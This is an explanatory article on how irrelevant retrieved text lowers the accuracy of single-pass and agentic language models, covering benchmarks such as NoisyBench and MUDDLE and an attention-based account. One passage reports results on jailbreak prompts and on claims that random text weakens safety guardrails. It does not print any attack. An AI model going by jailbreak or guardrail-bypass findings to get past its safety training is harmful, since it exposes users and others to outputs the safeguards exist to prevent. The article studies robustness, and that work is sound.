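# Distractor amplification in tool-using language models: how irrelevant retrieved text affects later turns

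## What is distractor amplification?

A large language model generates text based on its input, which may include distractors. A distractor is text that does not help with the task and may mislead the model, without anyone intending it to. Distractor amplification means that the same distractors reduce a model's accuracy more when it searches and reads over several turns than when it gets all its input at once and answers. For each way of working, the reduction is measured against the model's accuracy on the same task without the distractors.

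The question now matters in practice because models do much of their work over several turns. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) point out in *The First Drop of Ink* that systems which gather documents through repeated searches inevitably pick up unhelpful or misleading ones, and that such systems routinely hold more than 100,000 tokens before they answer. More turns could make this material more harmful or give the model more chances to recover from it, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger.

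### From one answer to a loop

A model's context is all the text it can read when it writes its next words: the instructions, the question, any documents, and whatever has passed between the model and its tools or users so far. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from a model.

In the simplest setup, the model gets all its input at once and answers in a single pass without calling tools, though it may write out some reasoning first. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) often works this way. A program searches a collection for passages that seem relevant to the question and places them in the context, and then the model answers. The gold passage is the one that contains the information needed for the right answer. A poor search may miss it or return it among a dozen unhelpful passages, and the model has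 no way to request more.

A tool is functionality, such as a search engine or a weather service, that the surrounding software offers to the model. The model never runs the tool itself. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the process. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a request for the weather in Paris. The application runs the code, then sends the model a second request containing the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output. The model then either answers or makes another call.

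Repeat this and the result is an agent, a language model in a loop in which it chooses tool calls, reads their outputs and continues until it answers. Write, call, read, repeat. One round of the loop is a turn, and the full record of the turns on one task is a trajectory. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop an early form. Their agent answered questions from Wikipedia with three actions: it could search for a page and get the first five sentences, look up the next sentence on that page containing a given string, or finish with an answer. They write the context at step $t$ as

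$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is something the agent observed and each $a$ something it did. The next action depends on the whole of $c_t$, including the oldest observation. Between actions the model also wrote free-form "thoughts". A thought has no effect on Wikipedia, but it joins the context like everything else, and later steps can draw on it.

Text stays in the context mostly because of how applications send conversations to the model. According to *Using the Messages API*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the interface is stateless by default, so the application sends the full conversation history with every request. (A beta feature lets the service keep the conversation so that the application doesn't have to resend it.) A page that a search returned at turn 2 is therefore in the input again at turns 3, 4 and 5, along with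 what the model itself wrote. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also tell developers to send the model's reasoning back with the tool outputs.

Retrieved text stays in the context until it is removed. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a worked guide to Anthropic's interface, describes two ways to remove it. Tool-result clearing starts, by default, once the context passes 100,000 tokens. It replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder and keeps the latest three. Compaction replaces the whole transcript with a summary, by default at 150,000 tokens. The agent in the guide needs these measures because it reads eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each. An agent that reads a handful of short web pages will finish long before reaching either threshold. Clearing also leaves the model's reasoning in the context, so a mistaken conclusion can remain after the page it came from is gone. Context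 contamination therefore includes both distractors and any conclusions drawn from them, as long as they remain in the context and can affect later steps.

### What counts as a distractor

Researchers sort distractors by how closely they resemble the task. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, a set of tests that adds three kinds of distractor to eleven existing datasets. Random documents have no connection with the question and imitate the output of an inaccurate search tool. Unrelated chat history imitates the way people use one conversation for several jobs, so that a request about tax may follow a long discussion of a birthday party. This history comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. Hard distractors are on the same topic as the question, or resemble it, but do not contain the answer. Some papers call these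 "hard negatives", a term from the training of search systems.

Gao and colleagues use a slightly different scale. Their "easy" distractor is a few sentences about green grass and blue sky, repeated over and over, which hardly anyone could mistake for evidence. Random Wikipedia passages come next. The hard distractors are Wikipedia passages returned for the question itself by BM25, a search method that ranks text by the words it shares with a query.

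Hard distractors need to be checked, because a passage may contain the answer, which helps the model, or change the correct answer, which makes the question invalid. Gao and colleagues used a second model to remove any passage that contained the answer, however it was worded. Lee and colleagues used a model to check for both faults and discarded 2.7% of their samples.

Search tools choose text because it resembles the query, so when they miss they tend to return hard distractors. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a neat case. The question is when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the passage gives the birth date of his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln. It has a Lincoln, a birth and a date, and all of it is true. It would be the gold passage for a question about the son. Whether a text is a distractor thus depends on the question, and how strongly it distracts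 depends on the model too. Amiraz and colleagues measure this by showing a model one question with one irrelevant passage and telling it to decline if the passage holds no answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model does not decline:

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{decline} \mid q, p),$$

with $q$ the question and $p$ the passage.

A page that gave the wrong year for Abraham Lincoln's own birth would be a false source rather than a distractor. A model that repeats that year has relied on a bad source, whereas a model that gives his son's birthday has mixed up two people. The distinction is sometimes unclear. Some of the passages that Amiraz and colleagues generated mention a wrong answer only to deny it, or only as a possibility. These passages assert nothing false, but they count as distractors because a model could still pick up the wrong answer from them.

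Failed tool calls also fall outside the definition. A call that returns an error or an empty list may waste a turn, but its output contains no competing answer for the model to adopt. Text that an attacker plants to steer an agent belongs to security research, and *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly distinguishes between threats from outside adversaries and an agent's inherent flaws.

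### An invented search over four turns

Suppose someone asks an agent which city the botanist Clara Whitcombe died in. Whitcombe, her namesake and all the pages in this example are invented. The correct answer is Cork, which is given in an obituary in a botanical journal.

At turn 1 the agent searches for "Clara Whitcombe botanist". The tool returns a museum's list of ferns she collected, which establishes who she was but doesn't mention her death. At turn 2 the agent searches for "Clara Whitcombe death", and the top result is an accurate page about a portrait painter of the same name who died in Lisbon in 1931. That page is a hard distractor, and it is now in the agent's context.

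At the start of turn 3, the model writes itself a note saying that Whitcombe died in Lisbon and that it should look for a botanical source to confirm this. It searches for "Clara Whitcombe Lisbon botanical garden" and gets a history of the garden that does not mention her. At turn 4, the model stops searching and answers "Lisbon".

The painter's page did harm at two points. At turn 3 it led the model to add "Lisbon" to the query, and at turn 4 it supplied the wrong answer. The first may be worse, since a search for "Clara Whitcombe botanist obituary" would have found the gold passage. The query with "Lisbon" also brought in the history of the garden, irrelevant text that the agent would otherwise never have read. The model's note is carried state, a conclusion that the model must reuse from its own earlier output. The note leaves out "portrait painter", so if the application had cleared the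 painter's page after turn 3, the mistake would have remained in the note without the detail needed to spot it.

When the same model gets the painter's page in a single pass, its context also contains the question, the list of ferns and the obituary. The model can still go wrong by taking the city from the wrong Whitcombe. But the page can mislead it only when it answers, because the obituary is already in the context and the model writes no search query that the page could distort.

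An agent can also do better than a single-pass model. Suppose the single-pass context lacked the obituary, as it might after a poor RAG search. The model could then reach "Cork" only if it knew the answer from training. The agent could still find it by noticing at turn 3 that "painter" didn't match "botanist", dropping the page and searching again. Recovery means returning to a correct path after a distraction has led the agent off it, and a model can recover by fetching new text only if it has turns left. The example shows how amplification could happen, but not whether it does or how often.

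### Three claims that run together

People who worry about distractors in agents often conflate three claims. The first is that distractors lower an agent's accuracy, which can be tested by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without them. This claim can be true even if nothing carries over from one turn to the next. For example, the painter's page might have appeared in the last search and affected only the answer.

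Another is that distractions propagate, meaning that a distraction at one step changes what the model does at a later one. The "Lisbon" in the turn 3 query is an example. It would still be propagation if the agent had then found the obituary and correctly answered "Cork", although the only harm would have been a wasted search. The best test is to remove the page, rerun the task and see whether the later query changes. Queries are one of several ways a distraction can carry over between turns.

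Weaker evidence comes from reading trajectories after the fact. Yao and colleagues did this by hand for ReAct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page. In 23% of the failures they examined, a search had returned nothing, or nothing useful, and they report that such searches derailed the model's reasoning and made it hard for the model to recover. This is consistent with propagation, but the category mixes empty results with distractors, and they did not rerun the failed questions with better search results.

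The remaining claim is amplification, meaning that distractors reduce accuracy more over several turns than in a single pass. It needs its own evidence because it can be false even when the other two claims are true. For example, if the same distractors lower accuracy by 20 points for both an agent and a single-pass model, there is no amplification, even if they also distorted many of the agent's queries. An experiment has to test both the agent and the single-pass model with and without the same distractors, then compare the two losses.

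Without clean runs (the same tasks without distractors), ordinary difficulty can be mistaken for amplification. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on dialogues made up of a request and two follow-ups. The best agent resolved 69.6% of individual requests and completed 39.8% of full dialogues. Failures need not build up over the turns to produce this gap, since three independent requests, each with a 69.6% chance of success, would all succeed only about 34% of the time. Every model also did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request, but the follow-ups depend on what came before and may just be harder. Comparing early turns with late ones cannot separate these effects from the effect of distractors. *LUMINA* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, notes that performance can suffer when each step depends on the last, but that several turns can also help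 by allowing retries.

A few experiments come closer to the comparison needed to show amplification. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) tests a model that reasons without tools, a full agent, and intermediate conditions on the same questions with distracting sentences added. Lee and colleagues report that their agents were more accurate than the underlying models on clean input but less accurate once distractors were present. The agents therefore lost more accuracy than the models did, which counts as amplification if both faced the same distractors.

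## How much does irrelevant text harm a model that answers in one pass?

Published estimates of how much performance a single-pass model loses to irrelevant text range from zero to 80%. Much of that variation comes from which text the experimenters add and how they average the scores, so it takes some work to find an estimate worth comparing with an agent's performance loss.

The measured harm also depends on what an experiment compares. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) tested Falcon-3-10B, a model with about ten billion parameters, on 3,600 questions from each of three question sets. The model answered each question once from memory and once with passages that BM25 had fetched from Wikipedia. Retrieval improved the average answer on all three sets, but on HotpotQA it made the answer worse for more than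 30% of the questions. Some of those losses are tiny, because Dado and colleagues scored each answer by how closely its meaning matched the reference, and the changes cluster near zero. The comparison also mixes the help from gold passages with the harm from distractors. To isolate the harm, an experiment has to give the model the information it needs every time and vary only the surrounding text.

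### The early experiments

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems and found that models can easily be distracted by them. Lee and colleagues give an example from a later, similar dataset, in which the problem begins with a cat and a dog and the added sentence mentions a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams. The numbers look useful for a calculation but are irrelevant to the question. Some newer models still have this weakness. *GSM-Noise* (2026) reports that noise can compromise the reasoning of open models such as the LLaMA and Qwen series, while closed models are less affected.

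In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in RAG, using irrelevant passages instead of stray sentences. According to the summary in *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), they found that how much a passage hurts depends on how it relates to the question.

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) divides irrelevant passages into "random" ones and "distracting" ones, which share a topic with the question. Distracting passages made answers worse, but random passages did not, and they sometimes improved answers when the experimenters placed them carefully.

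The finding about distracting passages has held up well, but the benefit from random text has not reappeared in the two newer tests that bear on it. When Luo and colleagues put two random documents beside the one that held the answer, the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini went from 76.3% to 76.7%, a difference of one question out of 270. With four random documents, it fell to 74.8%. In NoisyBench, random documents lowered the score in 75 of the 77 combinations of model and dataset, and in the other two the score stayed at 100. Neither test tried to reproduce the careful placement, so the original result may still hold in its own setting. In general, though, random text seems to do anywhere from no harm to a fair amount.

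### A scale for distraction

Amiraz and colleagues, including Florin Cuconasu, then replaced this two-way split with a scale, the distracting effect, which runs from 0 (the model always declines) to 1 (it never does). They write out a prompt that ends in "NO-RESPONSE", the reply for declining, and read off the probability that the model gives to that reply's first token. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything. A model may ignore the instruction to decline and answer from memory, which would raise the score of every passage for a given question by a similar amount, so they use the score to rank passages for the same question. One of their seven models, Falcon-3-3B, often answered regardless of what the passage contained and so looked distractible by almost everything.

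To find distracting passages, Amiraz and colleagues start with ordinary retrieval. They search Wikipedia for the question, discard any passage that contains or implies the answer, and keep the highest-ranked passage that remains. Their search tool is a dense retriever, which turns questions and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. This allows a neat variation. They subtract the vector of the answer from the vector of the question before searching:

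$$E(q, a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a),$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ its correct answer, $E_Q$ and $E_D$ the functions that produce the vectors, and $\lambda$ the strength of the push. The search then favours passages that are close to the question but far from its answer. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it returned almost the same passages as before, and with $\lambda = 2$ it wandered off the topic, so they settled on 1.

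Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote distractors for the study, because a small collection may hold no good ones for a question. It wrote four kinds: a true passage on a related topic, a hypothetical situation with a different answer, a denial of some wrong answer, and a wrong answer hedged with words such as "may have". On average, the hedged passages were the most distracting and the related-topic passages the least. The passage about Lincoln's son is of the related-topic kind, so more distracting examples are easy to find.

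Ordinary retrieval returns many such distractors. For example, one question asks when the animated series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the gold passage gives April 2005. The search also returned a passage about a different company's English dub, which reached the same channel in September 2007. This passage received the maximum score for all seven models. Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, was given both passages and answered "September 29, 2007".

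#### Why better search returns worse distractors

Many search systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the top results. When Amiraz and colleagues added one, the irrelevant passages in the top five became more distracting on average. With every search method they tried, higher-ranked irrelevant passages distracted the model more than lower-ranked ones.

They attribute this to selection. An irrelevant passage ranks near the top of the results only if it resembles a relevant one, for example by containing the right names or the right kind of date. That resemblance will probably mislead the model that reads the results too. A better search tool filters out the obviously irrelevant passages, so those that remain are more misleading. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, that models tend to make more mistakes with irrelevant passages from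 strong retrievers than with those from weak ones.

Better search won't eliminate hard distractors, and each one that remains may do more damage. This isn't a reason to use weaker search, because these averages cover only the irrelevant passages, and a stronger tool should also find the gold passage more often.

#### What one passage costs

Amiraz and colleagues then measured accuracy on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, with the gold passage in the prompt. They added either a weakly distracting passage (score below 0.2) or a strongly distracting one (score above 0.8). They tested each pair of passages in both orders and averaged the results, because models are sensitive to a passage's position.

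Across the seven models, adding one strongly distracting passage to the gold passage lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points, while adding a weakly distracting one lowered it by between half a point and about 5. Llama-3.2-3B answered 82.6% of the questions correctly with the gold passage alone, 79.4% with a weak distractor added and 71.5% with a strong one. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 81.1%, 80.1% and 75.2% in the same three conditions.

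Six to eleven points is a large loss from one passage when the right answer is right beside it. But passages were placed in the "strong" group because they had already scored as distracting, so a typical irrelevant passage would do less harm. Passages that distracted one model mostly distracted the others too, though scores for a single passage could differ widely. A passage saying that many people wrongly believe "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

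### Is it the topic or the length?

Each added distractor also makes the context longer, and models tend to do worse on longer inputs, so a drop in performance could come from length alone. Length probably matters little in the experiments above because the passages are short, but it could matter more for an agent that reads whole reports.

Luo and colleagues built MUDDLE to separate the two effects. People wrote and answered its 270 questions, and each answer is in one of 85 long documents. Each question comes with five contexts: the source document alone, the source with two or four hard distractors, and the source with two or four random documents.

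The hard distractors came from a search for documents on the same topic as the source. Claude models filtered out candidates that seemed to give away the answer, and a person checked the rest. The random documents are hard distractors from other questions. All the added documents therefore come from one pool and are 10 to 40 pages long, and the two kinds differ mainly in whether they share a topic with the question. Three models then answered from the text of the documents, and another model graded the answers. The table gives the percentage correct.

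| Model | Source alone | 2 random | 2 hard | 4 random | 4 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

With two documents, hard distractors lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 3 points more than random documents did, and with four, by 4 points more. The difference is statistically significant when the two sizes are pooled (p = 0.016). The clearest effect in the data is gpt-5-mini's drop of 5.6 points, or 15 questions, when four hard distractors were added to the source. Grok-4.3 dropped by a similar amount with four hard distractors, but two hard distractors did it no more harm than two random documents. Gemini-3.5-flash's score hardly changed, and it was slightly higher with four hard distractors than with four random documents.

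This is weak support for the view that topic matters more than length. Each figure comes from a single run, and the lengths don't quite match. At the median, the contexts with two hard distractors contain about 11% more text than those with two random documents, and with four the difference is about 6%. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate this difference from the effect of topic, and they call their result directional. The size of the losses may be the more useful result. None of the three models lost much more than 6 points, even with hundreds of thousands of characters in the context and four lookalike documents among them.

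### How Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench

The losses in NoisyBench are several times larger. Lee and colleagues assembled 2,766 problems from eleven datasets in four groups:

- RAG: SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, in which the model answers questions from documents.
- Reasoning: BBEH-Mini (logic), AIME25 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (science).
- Alignment: two multiple-choice sets on self-awareness and survival instinct, and BBQ, a test of social bias.
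- Tool use: the retail and airline parts of TauBench, in which the model serves a customer and calls tools.

Pham (2026) reports in *SealQA* that current models still can't reliably pick out the relevant documents from among many distractors.

Each problem appears once without distractors and once with each of the three kinds. For the random conditions, Lee and colleagues drew 100 documents or 20 chat histories per question. The RAG datasets came with their own hard distractors. For the other groups, the researchers instructed Gemini-2.5-Pro to write each one as a long, verbose document that makes the problem harder without changing its answer. The distractors come before the question, and most exceed 12,000 tokens in every dataset but AIME25.

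Some of the distractors were written to confuse the model, unlike the text a search tool normally returns, but Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores don't show that this inflates the losses. Two of its largest drops were on RAG datasets, whose distractors were not written for that purpose. Its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG and from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue. On AIME25, with distractors that Gemini itself had generated, it fell only from 87.7 to 83.2.

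Lee and colleagues tested seven models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest average score without distractors, 77.8. Its average fell to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chat history and 48.0 with hard distractors. Five datasets (MultihopRAG, MuSiQue, BBEH-Mini, BBQ and the retail part of TauBench) accounted for about 86% of the points Gemini lost to hard distractors. On the other six, it lost about 6 points on average.

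A high score on clean input did not protect models from distractors. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored lower than Gemini-2.5-Pro on clean input, at 72.0, but higher with distractors, at 50.2. In *GSM-Noise*, by contrast, the closed models were more robust. When Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally lost less, but the 14-billion and 32-billion versions did about equally well.

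The MultihopRAG scores warrant some caution. Hard distractors cut the scores of five of the seven models by more than half, while DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost less than 7 points each. The models' clean scores give no reason to expect such a large gap. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also scores 28.0 with hard distractors in the paper's main table but 61.0 in a second table, which lists starting scores for the training experiments. If the setup differed between those runs, it changed the score more than the distractors did for some of the other models.

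### Where the "up to 80%" comes from

With hard distractors, the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 32.4 to 6.3, a drop of 80.6%. It is a small model, with eight billion parameters and by far the lowest clean average of the seven. The abstract reports this result as a "catastrophic performance drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models", and the introduction repeats the figure for a group of models that includes Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose average fell by 38.3%.

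Even for that model the number owes a great deal to the kind of average. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the eleven scores,

$$H = \frac{11}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{x_{11}}},$$

which a single score near zero drags down almost by itself. With hard distractors, the small model scored 0.8 on TauBench's retail part. The term $1/0.8$ is 1.25, and the other ten terms together add up to about 0.49. Had the model scored a perfect 100 on all ten other datasets, its harmonic mean would still have been only about 8. Leave out the retail tasks and the fall shrinks from 80.6% to about 51%.

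The retail score was low to begin with, at 10.2 on clean input, and the way of scoring has something to do with that. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them succeed, TauBench's measure is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ all succeed. The other nine datasets use pass@k, the chance that at least one of the $k$ succeeds:

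$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

More attempts raise pass@k and lower TauBench's measure. If a model solves a problem half the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 0.4% chance of succeeding every time. Pass@k can therefore hide a real loss of reliability, while TauBench's measure turns a moderate loss into a very large drop. A harmonic mean of the two mostly reflects that drop.

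TauBench has another drawback as a baseline here, because the model serves a customer over several exchanges and calls tools instead of answering in one pass. The table below compares the reported averages with arithmetic means of the same scores, first for all eleven datasets and then for the nine without tools.

| Model | Harmonic mean, clean to hard | Fall | Arithmetic mean, clean to hard | Fall | Fall on nine datasets without tools |
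|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 to 48.0 | 38% | 80.2 to 57.0 | 29% | 26% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 to 45.6 | 35% | 73.3 to 54.2 | 26% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 to 47.6 | 34% | 75.8 to 57.1 | 25% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 to 50.2 | 30% | 75.4 to 59.8 | 21% | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 to 35.0 | 41% | 63.5 to 40.5 | 36% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 to 32.7 | 44% | 62.7 to 40.3 | 36% | 35% |
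| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 to 6.3 | 81% | 48.5 to 26.8 | 45% | 44% |

In NoisyBench, single-pass performance falls by about 16% to 26% for the four stronger models and 35% to 44% for the three smaller ones. These losses are well below 80%, but they are still heavy, and no model is robust even by the ordinary mean.

It is also much more than the roughly 6 points in MUDDLE. Several differences between the two could explain the gap. Luo and colleagues tested newer models. Their clean condition already contained a long document, whereas many NoisyBench problems are short until the distractors are added, so the clean and noisy versions differ greatly in length. Their questions also draw on a single source, while MuSiQue and MultihopRAG ask the model to combine facts from several passages, which gives it more chances to pick a wrong one.

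The content of the irrelevant text matters as well as its length. Lee and colleagues also tested mixtures of distractor types, shortening each type so that the total length stayed the same. The mixtures did more harm than any single type, and those that included hard distractors did the most. However, the test doesn't show how much of Gemini's fall to 48.0 would remain if the clean problems had been equally long.

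### Random text and the bias test

Lee and colleagues also claim that harmless random text can make a model misbehave and bypass its guardrails without an attacker. Their main evidence is BBQ, a test of social bias, on which they report that random distractors lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. But in their own table, both of the lower scores are for hard distractors. With random documents the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with random chat history they scored 84.0 and 85.0.

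Losses of 4 to 10 points matter, but they don't amount to a breakdown of alignment. The claim of a breakdown is better supported for the small models. Random documents lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's BBQ score from 82.0 to 54.0 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's from 73.0 to 52.6. The strong models also had larger losses on some other alignment tests. With random chat history before the question, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on survival instinct dropped from 84.4 to 53.7.

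An experiment in the paper's appendix mostly found the opposite. Lee and colleagues gave four models jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training, with and without random text. Gemini-2.5-Pro refused 38.1% of them on clean input and 49.0% with random documents added. Gemini-2.5-Flash's refusal rate rose from 42.0% to 57.5% with random chat history, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 82.3% to 75.9% with random documents. The models didn't become more likely to refuse harmless questions, so a general rise in refusals can't explain the increases. Random text evidently changes how models behave on safety tests, but the direction of the change wasn't consistent in these results.

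The version of the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a new subtitle, *How Test-Time Reasoning Fails with Contextual Distractors*. In its abstract, Lee and colleagues keep both the claim about misalignment and the reported drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models.

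## Why do a few distractors do most of the harm?

When a model reads about a thousand passages, turning a tenth of them into hard distractors can reduce its accuracy more than turning all the rest. Gao and colleagues called this the "first drop of ink" effect and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They explain it by how models divide their attention. Their explanation roughly fits this pattern, but models also do worse on long inputs that contain no distracting text.

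### Attention as a fixed total

A language model contains many attention heads, small components that decide which earlier tokens to draw on. Before the model writes its next token, each head gives every token in the context a score $z_j$ and turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{z_\ell}}.$$

The attention weights set how much each token contributes to the head's output. They always add up to 1, so a passage can gain weight only if other text loses it. The exponential in the softmax also magnifies differences in score. A token that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one that scores 4 higher gets about 55 times the weight.

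Now take a context with a gold passage of $T_g$ tokens, $T_d$ tokens of distractors, and $T_o$ other tokens, such as the question and the instructions. A share $p$ of the distractor text is hard, and the rest is weaker filler. Suppose every gold token scores $z$, every filler token scores $\Delta_e$ less, every hard token $\Delta_h$ less, and every other token $\Delta_o$ less. The gold passage's share of the total weight is then

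$$\alpha(p) = \frac{T_g e^{z}}{T_g e^{z} + (1-p)\,T_d e^{z-\Delta_e} + p\,T_d e^{z-\Delta_h} + T_o e^{z-\Delta_o}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $T_g e^{z}$ gives the result that Gao and colleagues derive:

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c},$$

$$a = \frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_e}, \qquad b = \frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_h}, \qquad c = \frac{T_o}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_o}.$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights relative to the gold passage: $a$ is the weight the distractors would get if they were all filler, $b$ is the weight they would get if they were all hard, and $c$ is the weight of the other tokens. The paper's definitions omit $T_g$, which makes all three too large but leaves the ratio $b/a$ unchanged. The derivation is also a simplification, because tokens within one passage get different scores.

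Hard distractors look more like the gold passage than filler does, so $\Delta_h$ is smaller than $\Delta_e$ and $b$ is larger than $a$. Each equal step in $p$ adds the same amount to the denominator. That amount matters most while the denominator is small, as the slope shows:

$$\alpha'(p) = -\frac{b-a}{\big(1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c\big)^2}.$$

The first hard distractors take weight mainly from the gold passage and the filler, while later ones take it mostly from other hard distractors.

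### A worked example

If $a$ and $b$ are both very large, the 1 and the $c$ hardly matter, and the formula simplifies to

$$\alpha(p) \approx \frac{1}{a} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + p\left(\frac{b}{a} - 1\right)}.$$

The shape of the curve then depends only on $b/a = e^{\Delta_e - \Delta_h}$. Suppose the two margins differ by 4, so that $b/a = e^4 \approx 54.6$. With 10% hard distractors, attention on the gold passage falls by 84%, to $1/(1 + 0.1 \times 53.6) \approx 16\%$ of its starting level. With 100%, it falls by 98%, to $1/54.6 \approx 2\%$. The first tenth of the hard distractors therefore causes most of the loss, and the other nine tenths remove only another 14% of the original attention.

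Removing most of the hard distractors also recovers little of the lost attention. In a context full of them, replacing nine tenths with filler raises attention only from 2% to 16% of its clean level.

Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in the roughly 1% to 2% of heads that do most to pick out relevant passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, easy filler scored about 7 to 10 below the gold passage, and hard distractors scored about 2 to 3 below it. The average gap between filler and hard distractors was 5.83, so one hard token received as much attention weight as about 340 filler tokens. At that ratio, if hard distractors make up a tenth of the distractor text, they receive about 97% of the weight that goes to distractors.

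These margins don't meet the condition for the approximation once $T_g$ is back in the formula. For a gold passage of 125 tokens among 128,000 tokens of distractors, with $\Delta_e = 8.3$, $\Delta_h = 2.5$ and $c$ ignored, $b$ is about 84 but $a$ is only about 0.25. The full formula still produces the early drop, with the gold passage getting 80% of the attention when no distractors are hard, 10% when a tenth are, and 1% when all are. With 4,000 tokens of distractors, the same margins give 99%, 79% and 28%, a much smaller early drop. So if the margins stay the same at both lengths, the effect should be strong in long contexts and weak in short ones.

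### Does accuracy follow the curve?

Gao and colleagues tested four open models on the question sets Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. At each context length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, they replaced filler with hard distractors in steps while keeping the total length fixed. The filler was either the repeated sentences about grass and sky or random Wikipedia passages. Each setting used 200 questions, with the passages in random order, and a second model judged the answers.

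The table shows results at 128,000 tokens with easy filler. Each cell gives the percentage correct with 0%, 10% and 100% hard distractors, followed by the share of the total drop in accuracy that had occurred by 10%. If every hard distractor did equal harm, that share would be 10%.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5, 29.0, 23.0 (82%) | 68.5, 35.0, 25.0 (77%) | 61.5, 43.5, 31.5 (60%) | 51.0, 26.0, 18.0 (76%) |
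| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0, 72.5, 62.0 (58%) | 96.0, 83.5, 77.5 (68%) | 92.0, 78.5, 75.0 (79%) | 70.0, 47.5, 48.0 (102%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0, 45.5, 32.5 (63%) | 81.0, 41.0, 32.0 (82%) | 86.0, 47.0, 28.0 (67%) | 68.5, 35.0, 18.5 (67%) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5, 84.5, 77.5 (50%) | 99.5, 95.5, 87.0 (32%) | 98.0, 94.0, 80.0 (22%) | 90.0, 76.0, 69.0 (67%) |

The paper gives the example of Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, reporting that 58% of the loss came in the first 10%. But according to the accuracy scores in its appendix, the figure for Qwen2.5-7B is 63%, and 58% is the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. Both are far above 10%, so the difference doesn't affect the argument.

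However, "a few" is relative to the length of the context. The passages are 100 to 150 tokens long, so a context of 128,000 tokens holds about a thousand of them, and the first 10% is about a hundred hard distractors. The first 1%, or about ten passages, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions by only 1.5 points.

#### Where the pattern fails

The effect is weakest in short contexts, as the full formula predicts. At 4,000 tokens with easy filler, the first 10% of hard distractors did not hurt Llama-3.1-8B's performance on Natural Questions or PopQA, and all the loss came from the distractors added after that. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a little under half the loss came from the first 10%.

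This pattern is also weaker in the largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which lost 18 points on PopQA at 128,000 tokens but only 4 of them in the first 10%. With 200 questions, 4 points is eight answers, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, the model's accuracy kept falling well past the point where the smaller models had mostly levelled off.

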